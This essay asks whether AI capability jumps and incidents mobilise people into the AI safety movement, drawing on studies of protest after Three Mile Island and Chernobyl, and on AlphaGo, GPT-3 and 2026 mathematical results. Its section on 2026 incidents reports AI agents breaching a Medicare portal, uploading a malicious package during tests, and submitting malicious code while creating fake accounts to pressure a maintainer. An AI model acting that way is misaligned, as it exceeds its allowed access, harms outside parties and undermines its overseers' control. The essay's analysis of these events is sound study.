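Walsh wrote that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available", and he never claimed that the accident did all this alone. The remark is quoted in *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a study concerned with radioactive waste. Three Mile Island Alert supplied such an ideology in Harrisburg. Its *Legal History of Three Mile Island* records that the group took part in the legal case against the second reactor, which failed after running for only 90 days.

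Groups elsewhere were ready too. An activist writing in Waging Nonviolence (2024) recalls answering a call from a national news agency that wanted a comment on the accident as it unfolded. The activist's group owned little more than a mimeograph machine, but it was already fighting nuclear power and reporters knew how to reach it.

In Austin, Texas, campaigners were trying to get the city out of a nuclear project. The Dickinsonian's *After Harrisburg nuclear incident anti-nuke campaign gains speed* (1979) reported that a February poll had shown nearly 60 percent of people in favour of the project. The city voted nine days after the Harrisburg accident, and the opponents won 49 percent. Nobody in Austin had to evacuate, so an accident can evidently move votes more than a thousand miles away, at least where a campaign is under way and a ballot is coming up.

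### Who joined, and who stayed at home

At Three Mile Island, the danger was close and the dispute dominated local politics, which made the case a hard test of Mancur Olson's claim that people leave collective work to others. *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (Walsh and Warland, 1983) compared activists with "free riders", people who shared a group's aim but took no part in the organized effort. Only 5 percent of residents were undecided about restarting the plant, but 87 percent of opponents and 98 percent of supporters were free riders.

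Roughly one opponent of the restart in eight took part in organized activity. That is a higher rate than the one in eighteen who marched against the missiles in the Netherlands, though joining a local group is different from attending one demonstration. Opponents were also more than six times as likely to be active as supporters in the same towns. Fear and anger may explain much of that gap, but supporters also had less need to organize because a power company and its lawyers were on their side.

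Olson's reasoning accounted for only about a quarter of the free riders. The most common reason, given by slightly more people, was not knowing there was a group to join. If some people living near a damaged reactor did not know about the local opposition, someone alarmed by a chatbot could easily never learn that an AI safety movement exists.

The activists were more liberal than the free riders, followed politics more closely, and were more likely to have opposed nuclear power before the accident. The accident seems to have led many of them to act on an opinion they already held.

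The best evidence that a sudden grievance can recruit strangers comes from Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*. They used a survey, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four local protest organizations. In two communities, people were less likely to join through established social networks and instead formed practical alliances with others who had the same grievance. In two larger communities, many activists had protested before, and they recruited through existing friendships. The groups still differed in their networks and ideas two years after the accident.

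One accident therefore produced both kinds of recruitment within a few miles. If AI follows the same pattern, a jump in capabilities should bring in friends of friends in places like San Francisco or Oxford, where the movement is established, and strangers elsewhere. But the strangers around Three Mile Island could find allies at a township meeting because their neighbours had lived through the same accident, an advantage that a worried ChatGPT user lacks.

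People who are new to a cause may also have protested before. Several hundred residents of the Three Mile Island area were honorary leaders of a large anti-nuclear rally in Washington on 6 May 1979. Ladd (1981), in *A social movement analysis of the American anti-nuclear movement*, surveyed 420 participants. About half were new recruits and about a third were core activists, while the rest had followed the movement without doing much for it. Ladd concluded that the accident was a major catalyst. Yet most of the demonstrators had been active in the big protest movements of the 1960s and 1970s, and existing relationships had also helped bring them to Washington.

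Closer to the plant, the crowd may have been less experienced. O'Brien (1979) reported in *The rally* that most of the demonstrators at the state capitol in Harrisburg on 8 April weren't the fiery activists familiar from the 1960s, though this was a journalist's impression. Some of the newcomers stayed active for decades. *To Fukushima with love* (2014), based on interviews with 31 long-term activists at Three Mile Island, suggests at least two types of activist, those inspired from within and those responding to a direct threat. The interviews can't show how many of each type gave up.

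### One cloud, four countries

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material drifted across Europe. The disaster allowed a much tougher test of Walsh's idea because it reached many countries at once. If a sudden grievance is enough to produce protest, these countries should have reacted similarly. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) compared West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland and found that their reactions differed.

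For the comparison, the researchers went through one national daily newspaper per country, such as *Le Monde* in France, and recorded the anti-nuclear protests it reported from 1975 to 1989. They then added up the protests and participants in each four-month period. When crowd estimates differed, they always used the highest one, usually the organizers', so that any exaggeration would be similar everywhere. Checks against other sources suggested that the newspapers had covered nearly all the important protests and were about equally selective.

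The last column of the table is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear energy unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear energy worthwhile.

| Country | The movement when the accident happened | Protest afterwards | Anti-nuclear lead in 1987, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Large campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf | Surge in both events and participants | 19 |
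| Switzerland | Dispute over a planned power station at Kaiseraugst | Slightly more events, many more participants | 10 (from a 1990 referendum) |
| France | Marginal since the early 1980s | Slightly more events, no significant rise in participants | -3 |
| Netherlands | Largely inactive since a failed campaign in 1981 | No change | 27 |

The German surge in protest began before Chernobyl. It started in 1985 over the plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people demonstrated less than a month before the accident. The movement already had organizers, public attention, a building site to protest at and powerful allies. The Social Democrats had opposed Wackersdorf since 1984, and a few months after Chernobyl they resolved to phase out nuclear power within ten years. The federal government still backed nuclear power, which made protest seem necessary, and the Social Democrats' support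 made it seem possibly useful.

The Dutch case is the strongest evidence against Walsh's argument. The Dutch were more hostile to nuclear power than the Germans in both 1978 and 1987, yet only a few dozen people attended the rallies held after Chernobyl. With an election close, the government had quickly removed the movement's target by postponing its decision on new power stations and ordering further studies. The Swiss government did much the same with Kaiseraugst in October 1986, and protest there grew no further.

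French officials told the public that the fallout had stopped at the border. All the major parties supported nuclear power, so hardly any politicians contradicted the officials. In Germany the federal government also tried to reassure people, but state and local authorities closed playgrounds and banned the sale of fresh vegetables. Lettuces were left in the ground at Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, while the authorities across the river in Strasbourg declared similar lettuces harmless.

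Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that political opportunity, especially the chance of success, matters more than the severity of a problem. They find that protest was most common where earlier campaigns had partly succeeded. Between 1975 and 1989, Germany had 26,000 participants per million inhabitants and Switzerland had 24,000. Participation was lower in the Netherlands (15,000), where the movement had stopped nearly all expansion, and in France (9,000), where it had stopped almost nothing. They also argue that success shapes opinion, because people who see no way to stop something tend to decide that it isn't a problem. That part of the argument rests on correlations across eight countries, and Britain fits it poorly.

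A good defense of Walsh is that the four countries did not receive the same dose. By the researchers' own figures, average exposure over the first year was moderate in Germany and Switzerland and low in France and the Netherlands, which matches the pattern of protest fairly well. They answer that nobody could have known this in the first weeks, when a change in the wind could contaminate a clean area overnight, and that parts of France recorded radiation at up to four hundred times the normal level. Their answer seems mostly right, since people can only respond to what they believe about their exposure. But the difference in doses still makes the comparison less clear than "same event, different reaction" suggests.

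Newspaper counts also don't show who the protesters were. Tens of thousands of Germans could have joined their first march after Chernobyl without knowing any activist. The study shows that a sudden threat produces a visible movement mainly where one already exists, but not whether newcomers joined through friends. Walsh could accept the first finding, and Koopmans and Duyvendak acknowledge in a note that he allowed for earlier mobilization around Harrisburg.

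Their deeper objection is to the term itself. Calling an accident a suddenly imposed grievance assumes that people felt wronged by it, which is what needs explaining. It also encourages researchers to study only the accidents that led to protest. Few people noticed, for example, when a fast-breeder reactor in the United States partly melted down in the 1960s.

The Three Mile Island accident happened twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. Company spokesmen gave reassurances about the accident that they then had to withdraw. In the first week, the accident took up 40 percent of television's evening news. Before the accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, support and opposition were about equal.

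These figures are some encouragement for people in AI safety who expect a limited disaster to alarm the public, because opinion can shift within days even if nobody has died. But the public may not notice the next accident. The Dutch and German cases suggest that AI safety advocates would also need an organization already at work and a pending decision for people to fight over.

### Whom does a new AI model hurt?

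ChatGPT's release was as sudden as a nuclear accident, but it left hardly anyone worse off that day. People chose to sign up for it and could use it without disrupting their working day, whereas residents near Three Mile Island had no choice about the accident there. AlphaGo and GPT-3 are even harder to describe as wrongs imposed on a population, since most people could ignore them without missing anything.

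The harm that the AI safety movement fears most is in the future, and nobody can feel it without being told about it. This needn't rule out a grievance. Western Europeans couldn't see or feel the fallout from Chernobyl either, and learned of it from officials and the news. In this respect a capability jump is much more like Chernobyl than Three Mile Island. But Germans could see from closed playgrounds that the authorities were worried. The nearest equivalent for ChatGPT came in Italy, where the data protection authority had it blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023 over concerns about privacy and the protection of children, not human extinction.

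Illustrators and translators have a more familiar grievance, which is lost work. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024, 26 percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI. Respondents chose whether to answer, so these shares may be too high for the professions as a whole. Still, an illustrator who loses a regular client notices the harm without any news coverage.

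However, her loss isn't sudden in Walsh's sense. Clients leave one at a time over several years, and she may never be certain that a machine replaced her. On 28 March 1979, by contrast, a whole district learned of the same threat together. People with this grievance also have different goals from the AI safety movement. Three American artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023 for using their work without permission. Even if they won everything they asked for, companies could keep building more powerful systems with licensed pictures.

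*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 Waging Nonviolence article by a member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tries to explain why there had been no mass mobilization over AI. It lists five things that movements need: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. The article argues that AI grievances exist but are fragmented, with each protest concerning a specific harm. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike, Google employees objected to a military contract, and campaigners took up the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Meanwhile, most people enjoy using chatbots and find the larger risks too abstract. According to the article, there had also not yet been a trigger event, such as a disastrous failure of an autonomous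 weapon or a data breach exposing millions of people to harm.

The diagnosis is persuasive, and it fits research on disasters and policy, summarized on MIT OpenCourseWare, which found that visible, concentrated and highly symbolic events mobilize groups more easily than diffuse ones. The historical evidence for it is weaker. The article says that Chernobyl mobilized the anti-nuclear movement, which is true of Germany but not of the Netherlands. It also credits Williams's case with pushing cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, months before his arrest. Both corrections support another of the article's claims, that trigger events usually strengthen existing movements and rarely create new ones.

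AI has produced at least one grievance that resembles those Walsh studied, though the cause was a data centre and not a model's abilities. In June 2024 residents of Memphis, Tennessee, learned that Elon Musk's company xAI was setting up a very large data centre in the south-west of the city. The company soon installed gas turbines to power it, and people nearby complained about the air. The project was sudden, it affected one district, and residents knew whom to blame. Even so, much of the organizing was done by an existing group, Memphis Community Against Pollution, which had started in 2020 as a campaign against an oil pipeline. The residents might not have objected to a data centre that ran cleanly, whatever AI model it was training.

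The comparison with Memphis also shows that capability jumps lack a pending decision for opponents to contest. A neighbourhood can contest a permit, as people around Three Mile Island contested the restart. By the time the public hears of a new model, the company has usually finished building it. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause gave people something to demand, but no authority was due to rule on it.

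### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

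Other companies' models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases involving Claude models. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

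These incidents fit Walsh's idea better than any capability jump does. Somebody suffered an intrusion they had not agreed to, and a named company was responsible. Breaking into a computer system is a crime when a person does it, so people can see that a rule has been broken without a theory of superintelligence. The excuses also resemble those at Three Mile Island, where residents blamed the company even though the causes were likewise a technical fault and human mistakes.

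Incidents such as an AI system breaking into a health insurance portal also lead more directly than job losses to the AI safety movement's own argument. Someone who hears about the break-in has reason to wonder whether the system's makers can control it, while an illustrator who has lost work has reason to call her union. After AlphaGo and ChatGPT, it took other people's arguments to raise the question of control.

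In other ways the breach is a poor fit for a suddenly imposed grievance. Nearly everyone in Australia has a Medicare card, so the people with a possible complaint were spread across a continent, and none of them would have noticed the breach on their own. Even their government didn't notice it for three months. The sudden event was the news, and its timing depended on when OpenAI told the authorities. The breach came close to one of the triggers Social Change Lab imagined, a data breach exposing millions, but the harm was too small to make anyone leave home. In the test incidents, most of the victims were companies, which tend to respond by fixing their security and calling their lawyers.

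One further case did affect an individual directly. During a July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The maintainer had a sudden, personal and identifiable grievance, much as a resident of Harrisburg did in 1979, but had no neighbours in the same position.

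The Chernobyl study offers a way to test whether such incidents mobilize people. News of all of them crossed borders within hours, so countries were about equally exposed to the information, but only Australia had its own public health insurance breached. If Walsh is right that the grievance itself mobilizes people, protest should have risen most in Australia, whether or not it already had a strong campaign. If Koopmans and Duyvendak are right, protest should have risen wherever campaigners were already organized and a government still had a decision to make about AI.

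## Who reacted to AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the mathematical results of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are too recent for anyone to have compared protest across countries. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol is old enough for a rough comparison, and most of its audience lived in East Asia. In an account published by TVO, Ontario's public broadcaster, Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who used to run Google's business in China, writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the games and that most Americans barely noticed them. If a sudden display of ability were enough to bring strangers into AI safety, many should have joined in South Korea and China in 2016. Instead, both governments announced large plans to build more AI.

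### South Korea's trillion won

Lee's defeat upset many South Koreans. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites a headline from the time about the "horrifying evolution" of AI, and a Go correspondent who said that the night had been gloomy and many people had drunk alcohol. Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye hastily called a meeting, where she described AlphaGo as a wake-up call and asked officials and experts to speed up innovation, overhaul regulations and create new industries and jobs. The government said the same day that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) by 2020, according to *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that the government also promised to support an AI research centre that several companies were setting up near Seoul.

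Officials can hardly have designed a programme of that size in two days, so the match more likely sped up or enlarged one they were already preparing. But Park's words make it clear that she thought the danger was South Korea falling behind, and the remedy for that is to build faster.

Professional Go players had more to lose than politicians did, but most of those whose reactions are known adapted. Fan Hui, the European champion, became an adviser to DeepMind after AlphaGo beat him. Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to about 50 preschoolers in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, felt that a crisis was coming after Lee's defeat. In May 2017, a stronger AlphaGo came to Wuzhen and beat Ke Jie, the world's top player. By then Qian was wondering how AI could help him, he told MIT Technology Review (*China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*). Lee retired in November 2019,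 saying that even the best human player now faced an unbeatable opponent. He sounded more resigned than outraged, and he accused no one of wrongdoing.

### China's "Sputnik moment"

In July 2017 China's State Council, the national cabinet, published a plan for AI (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The council wanted China to catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020 and lead the world by 2030, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Commentators soon called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 and led to the creation of NASA. CNAS (2017), an American think tank, made the comparison that August. Kai-Fu Lee told Newsweek (2019) that Ke's defeat by a Western program had been "a challenge and an inspiration" to people in Chinese technology.

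The evidence that AlphaGo caused the plan is weaker than its repetition suggests. CNAS, Axios and Quartz all relied on the same *New York Times* article, which cited two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government. Commentators also disagree about which match was the Sputnik moment. The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, dates it to Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, and Newsweek to Ke's in 2017. Newsweek says most of China watched Ke lose, but Axios reports that the authorities blocked live coverage. Quartz also noted that China's economic planning agency had agreed in February 2017, before Ke's match, to fund a national AI laboratory led by the search company Baidu.

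Some of those who drew the comparison stood to benefit from it. Kai-Fu Lee invested in Chinese AI companies, and American think tanks were urging Washington to respond to China. But two advisers said that the defeats influenced the plan, and the Council on Foreign Relations adds that many leading Chinese computer scientists had attended the games in person. AlphaGo probably raised the government's ambitions rather than creating them.

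Neither country seems to have gained an AI safety group because of the matches. The State Council's plan asked for laws and ethical standards to keep AI safe and controllable, but this was a request from officials rather than the start of a movement. The best-known Chinese organization concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, Concordia AI, started around 2020, and its founder, Brian Tse, had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. No South Korean group is known to date from the match. This doesn't prove that nobody reacted, since a reading circle in Seoul could have met for a year and left no record in English.

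If Jasper's and Walsh's ideas are right, equally exposed places should have responded alike, whether or not they already had a safety group. South Korea and China were more exposed than Britain or the United States, but the safety field kept growing mainly in Britain and the United States, where it already existed. This is closer to what the network account predicts and to what Koopmans and Duyvendak found after Chernobyl.

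It isn't a clean test, though. The match meant something different in Seoul, where a national hero lost to a foreign company, than in London. The main funders and most of the writing on existential risk were also in the English-speaking world. People in Seoul who felt alarmed already had a familiar explanation, national competition, and few would have known anyone who could offer a different one.

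### What people already worried about AI made of AlphaGo

Some people took AlphaGo as a warning about existential risk, but the best-documented of them had already been worried for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky reacted in January 2016, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, when DeepMind announced that it had beaten Fan Hui. He wrote on Facebook that this win, unlike computer chess and self-driving cars, was a sign that little time remained.

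In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky argued that this supported his side of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI might suddenly race ahead of humans, which had begun on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson answered that success at a narrow class of problems was little evidence of how hard general intelligence would be to build. AlphaGo doesn't seem to have changed either man's view much. That October, Yudkowsky also published an essay arguing that no event would ever work as a fire alarm for advanced AI.

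The field's growth in 2016 and 2017 has explanations other than AlphaGo. *Timeline of AI safety* omits AlphaGo from its highlights for both years. Its entries for 2016 include a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which helped make the subject respectable among machine learning researchers. The center's founder, Stuart Russell, had been warning publicly about advanced AI since 2014. For 2017 the timeline lists a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, and gifts to MIRI from people who had become rich through cryptocurrency. The timeline focuses mainly on organizations, publications and grants, so it could easily have missed individual recruits. But the omission would be odd if people in the field had noticed a wave of newcomers after the match.

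### GPT-3 and the argument from scale

What alarmed specialists about GPT-3 was less its writing than the way OpenAI had obtained it, by making GPT-2 much bigger. The company's scaling research of January 2020 gave a formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

L(N) ≈ (N₀/N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and N₀ is a constant. The formula holds when the model also has enough training data. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of roughly 16 percent. Skills that a small model lacks can appear as models grow, even though the improvement in loss looks modest. GPT-3 kept close to the trend. Anyone who believed the trend would continue could now predict better models from how much money companies were willing to spend.

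Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had written for LessWrong for about a decade, had made a less formal version of this argument in a February 2019 post. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes it at length. GPT-2 could not reliably count past five, and Alexander guessed that it would fail to add two four-digit numbers. He predicted that a similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn the pattern in sums and succeed. GPT-3 was a smaller step up, yet in OpenAI's tests it got all the two-digit additions right, about 80 percent of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. Readers who remembered Alexander's post could see his prediction coming true early.

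Several long-standing members of the forums published essays on scaling that summer, among them the pseudonymous researcher Gwern Branwen. In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher, asked on LessWrong whether the world was in an "AI overhang", meaning that a much larger system could already be built. By the estimate he used, GPT-3 had cost around $5 million to train, and the biggest technology companies could afford projects hundreds of times larger. Jones joined Anthropic the following year, so he is a plausible example of someone whom GPT-3 moved into safety work. But he was already reading the forum, since his post began as a reply to another post there by a former MIRI researcher.

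GPT-3 also preceded a change in timelines. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a long draft report estimating when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, and recent progress in language models was only one of several reasons. She too had been working on the question before GPT-3 came out.

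Dated posts like these are good evidence of the order of events, and they often show whom the writer already knew. They are much worse evidence about strangers, because insiders have more reason to post on a safety forum and get more readers when they do. A physics student who saw GPT-3's output on Twitter, worried about it for a month and then switched to machine learning would probably have left no record of this.

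### Who founded the new organizations

Organizations leave better records than individuals do. *Timeline of AI safety* dates several new ones to the two years around GPT-3, and their founders' histories are public:

| Organization | Started | A founder's earlier connection to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | 2020 | Linda Linsefors had helped to start AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, in 2018 |
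| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 and later directed research at OpenAI |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Paul Christiano co-wrote the same paper and led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend |
| Redwood Research | Apparently 2019, but grew in 2021 | Buck Shlegeris had worked at MIRI |

None of these people was a stranger to AI safety in 2020. Amodei had overseen the work on GPT-3, so the model can hardly have surprised him. His departure from OpenAI with several colleagues looks more like what happened to AIDS activists in 1986, when an event changed how people already committed to a cause pursued it.

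The new courses have a similar history. In 2021 an effective altruism group in Cambridge began running AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course by Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind. Late that year a student-focused existential-risk group at Stanford started a mentoring programme, now called MATS, for people who wanted to do safety research. On the network account, existing members would do this after a capability jump. But a course with open applications can admit strangers, so we can't tell from the founders' ties who the students were.

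The volunteers at EleutherAI came closest to being strangers to AI safety. They were hobbyists, students and programmers who gathered on the chat service Discord in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3. Some later took up safety work. Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a safety company, in 2022, and Leo Gao went to do alignment research at OpenAI. But Leahy had met people in the field before GPT-3. In 2019, as a student in Munich, he made his own version of GPT-2 and decided not to release it after discussions with people at OpenAI and MIRI. Less prominent volunteers may well have known nobody in the field. If so, they seem to have joined because they wanted to build something and started worrying later, whereas in a moral shock the worry is what leads people to join.

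Changes in funding also make GPT-3's effect in this period harder to isolate. Jaan Tallinn's grants, many of them for AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021. *Timeline of AI safety* attributes most of the increase to the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, along with a pledge he had made in 2020. An organization that started in 2021 might have been motivated by GPT-3 but funded by gains in Ethereum.

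### A capability jump with victims

The mathematical results of 2026 hurt their audience in a way that AlphaGo and GPT-3 mostly had not. AI had been settling open problems for months when OpenAI announced on 8 September that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize. OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them, of which 63 percent were full solutions.

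Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

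Few capability jumps have come with such clear evidence of what people expected. Häggström reports that days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035, and that a month earlier Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had suggested 2050.

Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, spoke to about 150 people at Berkeley. He warned the students there that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The audience grew angry and kept interrupting him, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The October release also shook established mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer wrote, "I am stunned," and said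 that a technique he relied on had turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The three organizers, who are at MIT, distributed the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and they warn against treating it as rigorous. Almost all the responses came before the October release, and all came before the Riemann proof.

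These mathematicians had much of what Walsh's theory requires. The threat arrived within months, affected a whole profession and came from companies everyone could name. One respondent explicitly assigned blame, objecting to talk of "a wave of progress happening to us" because individuals and companies were making concrete decisions. Another complained that the companies were using "my dream problems to train their kraken". Mathematicians also have departments, conferences and mailing lists, so they could find one another more easily than the average worried ChatGPT user could.

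Mathematicians did organize, but mostly within their profession. A new group, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned OpenAI's October release because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Brandenberger and colleagues wrote an open letter to their own department. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) proposed that universities hire people based on talks, discussion and mentoring instead of relying on papers alone. Hollywood screenwriters had responded to ChatGPT in a similar way. People tend to take grievances about their work first to the institutions that govern it.

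Some respondents were delighted rather than aggrieved to see old questions answered, and one expected these developments to end the culture of "publish or perish".

### Did any mathematicians turn to AI safety?

At least three of the survey's respondents answered a question about mathematics by writing that they were more worried about human survival. Another comment compared worrying about mathematicians' careers to a dinosaur worrying that the incoming meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach.

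The comments also give some idea of where this fear came from. One respondent wrote that many "informed and thoughtful people" expected everyone to die within a few years, and another mentioned extinction scenarios in the media. So the results probably added urgency to an argument these mathematicians had already heard, at least some of them through the news. Because the answers were anonymous, we can't tell whether they also had friends in AI safety.

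Only one published comment mentions possibly moving into AI safety. Its writer was considering the move "if I become sufficiently worried about existential AI risk" and able to make a difference. The organizers published a random half of the free-text answers, so there may be one or two more like it. That is still few compared with the roughly 186 people who had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

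After 20 November, people already in the movement quickly explained to others what the Riemann proof meant. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky called it the "obvious coal mine canary", a warning that people had named decades in advance. He reasoned that methods good enough for this proof should work on anything a computer can test, including ways of improving AI. He compared the announcement to a company revealing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but shows that the process works. Both images are condensing symbols, and they are much easier to grasp than a shoggoth in a smiley-face mask.

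Yudkowsky was right that some people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign beforehand. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that jobs would then be the least of mathematicians' problems. Surprise is usually hard to measure after the fact, but researchers could ask people like Sutherland what they did when the warning sign appeared.

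Other writers offered explanations that led away from AI safety. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared the proof to Move 37, a move by AlphaGo that astonished Go players in 2016, but focused mainly on what the proof meant for mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argued that mathematics was not under threat because a proof has to give people understanding. Nate Soares of MIRI accepted a suggestion made online that the problem had simply been easier than everyone thought, but replied that much more efficient ways to build AI might then also be easier to find than everyone thought.

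The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the proof frightened him more for humanity than for his profession. It gave him a new reason to worry, but he counts as an existing member of the AI safety movement because he had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for more than a decade.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is a better example of someone who changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he said that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He named the progress in mathematics as a really important reason, along with three months of debates on and off his podcast. He recalled in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that for a year and a half he had been one of the main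 people arguing that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which made his view hard to revise in public.

Patel published his essay a week before the Riemann announcement, so only the earlier results can have influenced him. He also had many contacts in AI safety. He had interviewed Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2023, and he thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the essay. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI may escape human control.

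Within two weeks of the essay, Patel had interviewed Christiano about AI systems that could overthrow a government, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), and hosted a discussion of what to do about a possible explosion in AI's abilities, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gave the subject time and an audience, but this hardly counts as mobilization, because interviewing such people was already his job.

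In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, disagreed with the Association for Human Mathematics but urged mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists to press AI companies on the pace of progress and the prevention of catastrophe. He had also just announced a course on the theory of AI alignment. But he had already worked on safety at OpenAI, starting in 2022, and had written a paper on quantum money with Christiano a decade before that. His course might recruit some students to AI safety, but they would have come through a teacher.

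No mathematician is publicly known to have taken up safety work because of the autumn's results. As of early December, this is weak evidence, because someone who decided to retrain on the day of the Riemann announcement would barely have had time to apply for anything. The survey respondent who was thinking about it would do so only if they were worried enough and believed they could make a difference. The proof might make a young mathematician worried enough, but they would probably need to talk to someone already working on AI safety to find out whether they could make a difference.

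## Public attention and opinion after ChatGPT

Mathematicians are a small profession with an unusually clear view of what AI can do. ChatGPT reached the general public, and researchers have measured the public's reaction to it much more closely than the reactions to AlphaGo or GPT-3.

The most direct measure of worry about extinction comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that raises awareness of existential risk. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Anyone who lists AI or a similar term, such as "robots" or "computers", counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. The question doesn't mention AI, so people who list it have made the connection themselves.

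Each survey had about 300 respondents. With a random sample of n people, the margin of error for a share p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 34 percent of 300 people, that comes to 5.4 percentage points.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error, in points | Average rise per month since the last survey, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 1.25 |
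| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 0.45 |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 1.25 |

The margin of error for a change between two surveys includes the error in both. The rise from 7 to 12 percent is 5 points with a margin of 4.7, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The 3-point rise over the following year is well within its margin of 5.5. The last two rises, of 9 and 10 points, are clearly larger than their margins. The series is therefore good evidence that many more Americans connected AI with extinction in 2026 than in 2022, but weak evidence of how the change was spread over the first year and a half.

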